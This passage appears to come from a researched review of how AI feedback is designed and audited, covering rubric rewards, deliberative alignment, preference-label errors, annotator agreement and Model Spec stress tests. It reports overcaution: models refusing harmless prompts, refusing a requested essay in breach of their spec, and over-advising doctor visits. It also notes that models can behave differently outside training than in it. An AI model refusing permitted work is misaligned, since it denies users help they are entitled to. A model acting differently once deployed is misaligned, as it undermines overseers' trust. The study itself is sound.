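Yazdani and colleagues tested the method on four sets of rubrics. One model trained with it met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the same model trained with the weighted sum. For two other models, the two methods performed about equally. Each result comes from a single training run. In groups of eight answers, the share of pairs with tied rewards fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. The method cannot separate answers with identical results on every criterion. Identical results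 are common, since more than half of the criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group.

The assumption of a single hidden quality also fails when criteria conflict. A more cautious headache answer may be less useful for quick relief, so success on one criterion could predict failure on the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a future version could estimate several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs. The method currently gives A and B different numbers, but the model still can't infer from a difference of 0.09 what either answer lacked.

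### Teaching the model the rules

OpenAI also tried giving the model the words. In deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024, a model learns the text of the safety policy and learns to reason about it before answering. Constitutional AI, by contrast, doesn't teach the model the text of its principles. The new method has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
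2. They place the relevant part of the policy in front of each prompt, and a model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out the poor examples.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. It has to recall rules that are no longer in front of it.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, using scores from the reward model that can read the policy.

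In one example, a user asked in a simple code for an untraceable way to make payments for a porn site, so that the police could not find them. The model decoded the message, recalled that the policy forbids helping someone break the law, and refused. If the policy covered headaches, a model trained this way could recall the rule about naming warning signs and apply it. The last training step still reduces the policy to a score, but by then the model has learned the rules in words and can cite them.

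OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing malicious requests while answering harmless ones. But o1 was the only one of these models trained to reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from learning the policy.

OpenAI still relies on this ability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says reasoning allows the model to follow "specific guidelines and model policies". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete, because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

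A rule that a model has memorised is also harder to amend than one in a document, because the developer has to retrain the model. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* avoided this by including the principles with each prompt. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a similar method used while the model is answering. The model first reasons about the helpfulness rules, applies the safety rules, and then checks its plan against all of them.

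### Is a rubric for one prompt a standard?

An explicit normative standard has to apply to new cases. Mu and colleagues' propositions do, because the same statement about judgmental language applies to every refusal. Many of the criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* are limited to one question. "Recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate" is useless for the next patient, and is more like a jury's finding than a rule of law. Another criterion, explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance, would be good advice for many patients, but it belongs to a rubric used for only one question.

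The medical dataset contains about 155,000 criteria, and the method doesn't require them to be consistent with each other. The model that writes the rubrics starts from scratch with each prompt, so, like the judge models trained on written reasons, it can rank quick relief above caution for a headache and do the opposite for a sore throat.

Using one general rubric for every prompt isn't a good solution either. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. It worked less well than separate rubrics because it left out each prompt's specific requirements and the common mistakes in answers to it. A judge model checking for "correct information" about sodium bicarbonate still needs the right dose to check against. Developers therefore need specific criteria for training, general ones for a standard, and a record of how the two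 are related.

Fixed headings provide a small part of that record. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of dimensions as headings, such as whether the reasoning rests on evidence in the recording. For every question, a language model writes one criterion under each heading. A reader could collect all the criteria under one heading and compare them, so the headings resemble the issues into which Bench-Capon divided trade secrets law. But a heading doesn't state how to decide the issue. The program also revises the criteria during training, and the ones it keeps are reused only in later rounds of the same question.

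Rao and Callison-Burch complain that researchers keep rebuilding evaluation tools instead of accumulating knowledge. Their software makes rubrics easier to reuse. Sharing rubrics would make conflicts between them easier to notice, though somebody would still have to resolve the conflicts.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, combines general rules with particular cases. It has decision rubrics for grey areas, such as one that has a model consider whether an action with side effects can be undone and is in proportion to the goal. It also has worked examples, including one in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer gives the plan, while the rejected one begins by demanding an ethical justification. This example could have been a bare preference label, but the document places it under principles about intellectual freedom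 and not judging the user, so a reader can apply the same reasoning to a plan for a casino.

OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs rulings to clarify it. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and many revisions begin with a case in which reasonable people read the text differently. OpenAI also reports that people can often agree once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to see where they disagree.

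Rubrics for single prompts could build up a standard in much the same way if each criterion cited the general rule behind it. In the headache rubric, "tells the user to get help if the pain is sudden and severe" would cite the rule "name the signs that call for a doctor". A program could then gather every criterion that cited this rule. If the rubric for a question about hiccups gave warning signs no weight, a reviewer would have to correct that rubric or add an exception to the rule for symptoms that are rarely serious. The next rubric would start from the amended rule. The rubric methods from 2025 and 2026 described here have no step that carries decisions from one prompt's rubric to the next.

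## What can an auditor check in each kind of feedback?

Suppose a language model keeps telling people with mild headaches to see a doctor. An outside auditor wants to know why, whether the developer intended it, and what to change. How much the auditor can find out depends on what the developer recorded during training.

Before reading any feedback, the auditor can find out when the habit appeared. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and the auditor can ask each copy the same 200 headache questions. If the share of answers recommending a doctor rises from 20% to 70% during preference training, the auditor should examine the preference data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports a similar comparison for Olmo 3, an open model, in which values relevant to safety grew stronger while the model learned from example answers and weaker while it learned from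 preferences. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that an earlier Olmo model became much more willing to answer certain harmful requests during preference training, and traced the change to particular preference pairs.

Outsiders can do this with Olmo because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the model's checkpoints and the preferred and rejected answers. With most commercial models, only the company that made them could.

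### Bare labels

When preference labels come without reasons, an auditor can start by counting which kind of answer annotators preferred. Suppose 60 pairs each compared an answer recommending a doctor with one recommending a home remedy, and annotators preferred the doctor answer in 45 of them. That count probably explains why the model tends to recommend doctors, but not why annotators preferred those answers. Statistical methods for recovering the annotators' standards could only suggest possible reasons. The auditor also can't tell from the count whether the 45 labels were mistakes.

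The usual quality check is unlikely to help an auditor find bad labels. Developers test a reward model on labels they kept out of training and measure its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. To examine how well this measure detects bad labels, Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The table gives results for the smaller of two reward models.

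| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the reward model changed its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of the labels reversed, the reward model chose differently on 11.3% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This means that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference.

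Accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are. If annotators choose answer A with probability p, and someone reverses a random fraction s of the labels, the share of labels for A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

With p = 0.73 and s = 0.3, the share falls to 0.59, and the Bradley-Terry gap, which is A's reward advantage, shrinks from about 1 to 0.37. Accuracy on this pair stays the same because A still scores higher. In Wu's experiments, the average gap for a reward model with 86 million parameters halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%. These errors were in addition to any already in the data, and the researchers who built HH-RLHF had agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time.

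Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu evaluated the picks for 200 prompts, with N as high as 64, using a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and with 50% reversed, the picks were no better than random. But every reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working. The rise is expected, since the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 8, whatever the scores measure.

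Random errors also do less damage than systematic ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Pairs with small gaps therefore matter a great deal, and the headache pair may well be one of them.

If the annotators all misread an instruction about medical advice, their test labels would contain the same mistake as their training labels, and a reward model that learned the mistake would be marked correct. Even correct test labels might not reveal the problem, because forty pairs about headaches would make up less than 0.5% of HH-RLHF's 8,552 test pairs.

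### Tests that can catch bad labels

To find errors in bare labels, an auditor has to compare them with something else. Wu detected corrupted labels by comparing a reward model's scores, pair by pair, with those of a model trained on the original labels. This method caught 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in every trial. But an outside auditor seldom has labels known to be clean.

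An auditor can also compare each label with labels on similar prompts. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) did this for HH-RLHF in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model one of these neighbours with its label and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the original label. They flagged the 5.3% of pairs with the most unusual results, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most.

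Gemini rated 32.4% of the flagged pairs as flawed, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones, for a total of 3,873 flawed records. In some, annotators had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Many of the flagged labels looked ordinary on their own, and filters that scored each record separately missed more than 99% of these. No people checked Gemini's ratings. When Song, Watson and colleagues audited the test data with three different models, all three models' ratings matched on only 48% of pairs, so "flawed" partly means that the label differs from Gemini's choice.

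This method could find one headache label that conflicted with the rest. But if nearly all the headache labels favoured the doctor, none of those would stand out, because each would agree with its neighbours.

Influence functions suit the headache audit better because they start from the behaviour the auditor is worried about. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each training label increases a reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons. The auditor could write 50 comparisons in which the better answer to a mild headache is a home remedy, then calculate

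influence of a label = −gᵀH⁻¹h.

Here g is the gradient of the error on the trusted comparisons, the direction of change in the reward model's parameters that increases that error fastest. The vector h is the gradient of the loss on the training label, and H adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves. A large positive influence means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons.

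Min and colleagues used trusted comparisons that favoured concise answers to look for HH-RLHF labels that rewarded needless length. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call, compared with 13 wrong among 100 random labels. The method was much less accurate when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset. It also finds only labels that conflict with the auditor's standard, so an auditor whose standard was wrong would get a list of good labels.

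*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tests labels against several standards at once by rescoring 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Two general reward models agreed with about 74% of the labels, but a scorer trained on safety agreed with only 45.2%. The labels seem to favour helpfulness over safety where the two conflict, although they don't record that choice. The headache auditor could run the same test with one scorer that favours caution and another that favours quick relief.

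An auditor can test suspicious labels most directly by removing or reversing them and training again. Movva and colleagues made a reward model safer by reversing labels that had favoured compliance with harmful requests. But Rosser and Lee had little success with most of the broad habits they studied, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the training examples that various methods identified as causes of a habit usually worked no better than removing random ones. They studied example answers rather than preference labels, but an auditor of preference labels could also find plausible causes without being able to fix the model.

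### Labels with rationales

If the annotators explained their choices, the auditor can read the 45 explanations in favour of the doctor. Suppose 20 annotators wrote that the guidelines forbid recommending drugs, 10 praised the answer's tone, and 15 wrote something like "better response". The auditor can then ask the developer whether the guideline was meant to cover aspirin. The 15 vague explanations don't help the auditor. A third is a realistic share, since more than a third of the justifications in Wu's swap experiment were too generic to trace to either answer.

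The auditor can also give new annotators the same pairs without the guideline to test whether it affected the choices. If the doctor answer wins much less often, the developer should probably rewrite the guideline and collect those labels again.

This would explain the labels, but the model may have learned something else from them. If the developer trained on the labels alone, as NVIDIA's software does with HelpSteer3, the model never received the explanations. It might have learned to avoid recommending drugs, or to recommend doctors for everything. To tell these apart, the auditor could ask the model about a stiff neck, which stretching might relieve. A model that has learned only to avoid drugs could suggest stretching, while one that has learned to recommend doctors for everything would tell the user to see a doctor.

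### Critiques

A critique can help the auditor find the step that added the advice to see a doctor. Suppose a draft recommended aspirin, a critic objected that it ignored rare but dangerous causes of headache, and the rewritten answer told everyone to see a doctor. The auditor can run the rewriting step again without the objection. If the new version recommends aspirin, the objection probably caused the change. If it still recommends a doctor, the model doing the rewriting may already tend to give that advice. The auditor can't run this test if the developer kept only the final answer.

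Critiques also exposed a serious error in UltraFeedback, whose records included a language model's critique of each answer and an overall score. Argilla's *notus-7b-v1* recounts that the data company's staff sorted the answers by score and noticed that many of those at the top were bad. When they read the critiques, they found harsh criticism of answers that had mostly scored 10, the highest possible score.

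In a GitHub post of 27 November, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) explained that answers scored 1 or less had ended up with high scores. Argilla also reported the bug to UltraFeedback's maintainers. A colleague used a program to rate the tone of the critiques and found about 1,800 answers with a top score and a negative critique. The program made mistakes, such as rating a complaint about an empty answer as 99% positive, so people still had to read some of the critiques.

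If the record had contained just a label, nothing in it would have contradicted the wrong score. An auditor could still have noticed that a chosen answer was bad, but only by judging the answers again.

Argilla stopped using the overall scores and instead ranked answers by their average rating for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. This changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs. Wu attributes these changes to the bug, but most of them probably came from using a different standard, because Argilla had narrowed the bug down to about 2,000 of the dataset's more than 60,000 examples.

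Ordinary tests of the trained models barely showed the difference between the two versions of the preferences. According to Argilla, the models Zephyr and Notus differed only in which version they learned from. Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark and Notus won 91.4%.

### Rules and their scores

With a rule-based reward, the auditor can look for a rule that favours sending people to a doctor. If there isn't one, the cause may be a mistake in applying the rules. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a system that makes such mistakes easier to find. A language model records findings about each prompt and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wants steps to follow, and whether the answer is mainly a refusal or deflection. Eight written rules convert these findings into one of five verdicts, and a fixed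 ranking of the verdicts determines which answer wins.

Suppose the system counts "see a doctor" as a deflection. The table shows how two mistaken findings would reverse the headache label under these rules.

| | Correct findings | Mistaken findings |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Benign | Chemistry and biology |
| User wants step-by-step instructions | No | Yes |
| Verdict on "take an aspirin" | Helpful compliance | Harmful compliance |
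| Verdict on "see a doctor" | Unjustified refusal | Justified refusal |
| Preferred answer | Aspirin | Doctor |

An auditor could correct the findings and recompute the label without calling the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 of their labels from the stored records. They also proved that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same findings, and that no rule covers 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of findings.

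These checks don't show that the findings are right. Judged against the majority view of six people, the language model wrongly reported a request for steps in 43 of 182 prompts. The rules are also crude, because they count any substantive answer to a practical request on a sensitive topic as harmful, even if the answer offers a safe alternative. Still, an auditor can see and dispute both problems. When the same language model chose verdicts directly, it reversed 93 of the 443 labels the researchers compared, and an auditor would have had no findings to examine.

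Even when a rule is applied correctly in the training data, the model may not learn it. In 373 of the 465 training pairs, the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected answer was an unjustified refusal. The trained model still refused about 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit of a gap between a written aim and what a model learned. Users and employees had noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Responses using its optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That personality's written instructions asked for playful language and a sense of the world's strangeness, and OpenAI had not meant to encourage goblins in particular.

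OpenAI compared training answers to the same task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with the words higher. This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's own answers had also entered later training data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

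The auditor in the headache example could use the same method, collecting answers to the same question with and without advice to see a doctor and checking how each reward scores them. A reward for responsible answers might favour the ones with that advice even if no rule mentions doctors. But OpenAI had access to its own rewards and training outputs, and an outside auditor would need the company to provide them.

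Whatever the records contain, the auditor has to test the trained model to find out what it learned. For the headache case, the records can establish the following:

| Record | Why the doctor answer won | Whether the developer intended it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare labels | A pattern across many pairs, but not the reason for it | Unknown without other documents | Labels that conflict with a standard the auditor supplies |
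| Labels with rationales | The reasons annotators gave, if they were specific | Partly, if annotators cited an instruction | The instruction, and labels that relied on it |
| Critiques | The fault a critic found in the other answer or an earlier draft | Partly, if the critic cited a principle | The critique, the principle or the rewriting step |
| Rules with scores | The rule, finding or weight that decided the result | Yes for the written rule, but not for its side effects | The rule, the finding or the weight |

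## Which kind of feedback gives the most consistent judgements?

In experiments so far, judges have agreed most when they had detailed written rules with rulings on difficult cases. A short list of principles improves agreement much less, because each judge still has to decide what the principles mean and how to combine them. An auditor who finds a sensible rule in a developer's records may therefore still not know whether two annotators would apply it the same way. There is less evidence about rationales and critiques.

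### Bare labels compared with principles

A bare label doesn't state a standard, so researchers who want to check the label against a standard have to supply one. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used 21 principles from an earlier public consultation, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers in two datasets of safety comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, GPT-4o decided which answer, if either, each principle favoured.

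The principles are in consensus when at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict when they favour different answers. The researchers give the headache pair as one example, since the aspirin answer is more helpful and the doctor answer does more to refer the user to an expert. Conflicts occurred in 15% to 20% of pairs.

When the principles are in consensus, an annotator who follows them has no choice to make. Buyl and colleagues therefore define

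arbitrariness = labels that go against a consensus / all labels on pairs with a consensus.

For human annotators, this was 28.9% on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for some of these labels. The annotators did not work from this list of principles, and a consensus may consist of one principle while the other 20 favour neither answer. An annotator could have gone against it for a good reason that isn't on the list, such as clarity. The figures also depend on GPT-4o, because its judgements about which answer each principle favours determined the consensus. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on HH-RLHF. Using a different model to apply the principles would probably have produced a different consensus for some pairs.

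When principles conflict, the labels show which ones annotators put first. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers in 100 pairs, and annotators side with "avoid harm" in 73. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight w, chosen so that

P(annotator sides with principle 1 over principle 2) = sigmoid(w₁ − w₂)

fits the observed shares as closely as possible. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of answers, so a 73% share corresponds to a gap of about 1. They then rank the principles by weight and count how many pairs of principles two annotators put in opposite orders. The result is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones, and unrelated rankings would average about 50%.

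| Ranking compared with the human annotators' | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model built on Mistral | 21% | 16% |
| Llama before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama after RLHF | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 44% | 48% |

The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but training language models with them did not bring the language models any closer to those priorities. This may reflect the test more than RLHF, because the researchers asked the language models to choose between two answers, whereas RLHF had trained them to write answers. Llama also went against the consensus in about two thirds of cases on HH-RLHF, which is worse than guessing, so it may have struggled with the comparison task.

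### Raters who contradict themselves

Annotators also disagree with each other. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two of the language models tested as annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples from the BeaverTails dataset, even when both models came from the same family. Earlier research had found that people disagree more than models on such tasks.

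One person's judgements can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who rated the harm of a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 out of 100, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Their finding that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

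inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings of prompts about privacy are no more alike than ratings picked at random. People with below-average ratios, who were more consistent, gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, so removing the less consistent half makes the verdicts stricter.

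The paper's appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts, or about 11%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The paper attributes the 18.6% figure to removing inconsistent annotators, but it seems to count both sets of changed verdicts, though even 11% would mean that the choice of panel matters.

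It is less clear that the stricter verdicts are better. On this measure, someone who gives every prompt about animal cruelty 90 and every prompt about privacy 20 will look very consistent, more so than someone who reads the prompts more carefully and distinguishes teasing a cat from torturing it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. *PluriHarms* (2026) also notes that its annotators were all based in the United States and rated prompts in English, without seeing any model's answers.

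### Do guidelines and reasons help people agree?

The clearest evidence for written guidelines comes from an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups, and every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
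| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because most of its labels were of one kind. Its agreement of 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

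The short definition made no measurable difference. People who received it also disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal feeling, which suggests that both groups applied their own views. A developer who gives annotators one sentence on "helpfulness" may therefore be collecting personal opinions without meaning to. If the developer does want to survey opinions, low agreement is a finding about the public, and guidelines that removed the disagreement would hide it.

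*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) also found that specific criteria raised agreement between annotators of toxic language. Two sets of labels made without the criteria agreed more with each other than with labels made using the criteria. The criteria apparently changed what annotators counted as toxic, as well as reducing the variation between them.

Guidelines can become too long for people to follow. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe definitions of harmful content they wrote at Cisco with AI help. The definition of harassment has more than 300 lines, including required elements, exceptions and worked examples. Three people and three language models used these definitions to label conversations from a safety benchmark. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves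 on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38.

Berlin and Swanda examined cases where most of the annotators disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators chose only the category that seemed to fit a conversation best, such as financial harm, when they should have answered yes or no for each category. Others flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the definition required one. Berlin and Swanda think that people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

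Models disagreed much less when they had long definitions. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether there was harassing content 47.2 times per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and 1.5 times per 1,000 with the long one. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold.

Part of this improvement may come from narrowing what counts as harassment. Many of the new rules were exclusions, such as one for fiction with no real target. If the exclusions leave very few conversations that count as harassment, two models will rarely disagree because both will almost always answer "no". Narrowing probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the models' labels also matched expert rulings better with the long definitions than with shorter ones.

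Requiring reasons might make annotators more consistent too, but there is little direct evidence. Every HelpSteer3 annotator had to write reasons, so there is no comparison group. In Wilson and Schooler's experiments, students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found that judge models grading medical conversations also matched physicians less well when their instructions required an explanation before the verdict. But those instructions differed in other ways too, so the explanations may not have been the cause.

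Annotators who all read the same critique may agree because it points them to the same fault, even if the fault isn't real.

### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Suppose a developer has three principles for the headache question, and the doctor answer now reads "See a doctor if it is sudden and severe."

| Principle | Favoured answer |
|---|---|
| Offer a step the user can take at once | Aspirin |
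| Use a friendly tone | Aspirin |
| Name the signs that call for a doctor | Doctor |

A majority vote across the principles picks the aspirin answer. A program that follows whichever principle has best predicted past labels might pick the doctor answer. A judge model that reads the whole list could pick either, depending on how much weight it gives to the warning. As in the discursive dilemma, the result depends on how the separate judgements are combined, which the list doesn't specify.

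Clifford and colleagues measured how often different ways of applying the same list of principles lead to the same choice, using lists recovered from three preference datasets. A judge model and a majority vote of the principles picked the same answer in 73.4% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78.4%. Clearer principles help, but more than a fifth of the choices still depended on the method of applying them.

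Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. One model asked the same question twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models would have appeared even if a single model had been asked repeatedly. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0%. Models also agreed slightly less often about whether a refined principle applied, mainly because the weakest model did worse with the more complex wording.

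To turn the list into a decision rule, a developer would have to specify when each principle applies, which one wins in a conflict, and what to do if none applies. Lyu and Rahmani's written rules and fixed ranking of verdicts do this, but two judges could still disagree about the findings that the rules depend on.

Judges may also differ over whether to follow a rule's wording or its purpose, as courts have long done with statutes. A judge who takes "Do not give medical advice" literally would reject the aspirin answer, while one who thinks the rule exists to prevent dangerous advice might allow it as an ordinary remedy. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five judge models on 56 rules and found that whether they leaned towards wording or purpose depended on both the model and the rule. A developer who wants every rule read literally therefore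 can't rely on the choice of model alone, and also needs to tell the judge to read rules that way and check that it complies.

### Stress-testing a published specification

A developer can look for gaps in a standard by writing requests that make its principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this on a large scale:

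1. They took 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in Claude's conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Language models wrote requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. Twelve models from four companies answered each request.
4. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.
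5. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value produced the larger one.

More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among the twelve models. The models did not share one specification, though, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that any specification is ambiguous.

Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models trained to follow the company's Model Spec. Three judge models read the spec and voted on whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 0.7% of the cases where they agreed most closely and 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one such case, helping with a request risked breaking a safety principle, while refusing broke the principle of assuming that users mean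 well.

The judges also disagreed about compliance. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. For example, one parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the curriculum compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because it left out well-established science. A sentence in the document about misleading omissions could settle this disagreement. Such disagreements also make the 9.7% figure uncertain, since it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as non-compliant.

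Some very different answers all complied with the Model Spec. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. An annotator would probably prefer a refusal with suggestions to one without. The label would record a distinction that the Model Spec did not make, but without a reason, nobody could confidently add that distinction to the document.

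These models are from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists with newer models and more detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda found 191 remaining disagreements between three leading models under their long definitions. In most of those they checked, the models cited real but different provisions of the same document. A person could settle these disagreements only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document was meant to specify but did not.

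### Agreement and correctness

If every annotator applied the rule "prefer the longer answer", they would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. They would also all choose the longer of two answers about headaches, even if it recommended a dangerous dose.

In a less artificial example from the stress test, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges considered this a breach of the Model Spec's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The models' agreement with each other doesn't show that they followed the spec.

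Han and Kim tested whether making judges agree also makes them more accurate. They gave five judge models rubrics for grading news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, and identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrote those clauses without seeing any human ratings. On news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 from about 0.58, on a scale similar to kappa, but the judges' agreement with human experts did not measurably change. Rewriting the same number of other clauses did not make the judges agree more, so the extra agreement came from clarifying the disputed ones. The rewrites had no clear effect on the other two tasks.

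The judges had apparently settled on a shared reading that was no closer to the experts' than before. Any developer who uses disagreement between models to find gaps in a rule and then lets a model fill them runs this risk. Berlin and Swanda use a similar process, but a person reviews each proposed change and decides what the category should mean.

A bad rubric can mislead people as well as models. In a *RubricBench* (2026) experiment, people chose the correct answer in 92% of pairs when they used rubrics written by people, but in only 61% when they used rubrics written by Gemini. The same switch lowered Gemini's accuracy from 83% to 54%, barely better than guessing. These drops suggest that the fault lay in the criteria and not in how carefully people or Gemini applied them.

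Agreement between judges is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the correct answers. To find out whether a clearer rule has also made judgements better, a developer has to compare some of them with rulings by people who have the authority to say what the rule means. Those could be the people who wrote a company's policy or, if annotators represent a public, members of that public.

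## How does each kind of feedback drift, and how is it corrected?

Judgements that matched the right rulings last year may no longer match them. The table uses the headache question to show four things that can change.

| What has changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The annotators' criteria | After reading dozens of answers that only say "see a doctor", annotators start to mark that advice down. |
| The developer's policy | The developer begins to allow advice about ordinary painkillers, but keeps training on labels that penalised it. |
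| The trained model | The model learns that a list of warning signs earns points, and adds one even to answers about hiccups. |
| The judge model | The developer installs a new judge model, which reads "names the warning signs" more strictly than the old one did. |

In each case, the developer may notice only that scores no longer match what people think of the answers, but the right fix depends on which of the four has changed.

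### Criteria that change during grading

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues. In its study, nine people who built products with language models used a tool to create automatic checks for a model's answers. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded answers with a thumbs up or down, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades.

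Grading changed the participants' criteria. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad answer. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant admitted giving bad grades to answers they didn't think were bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

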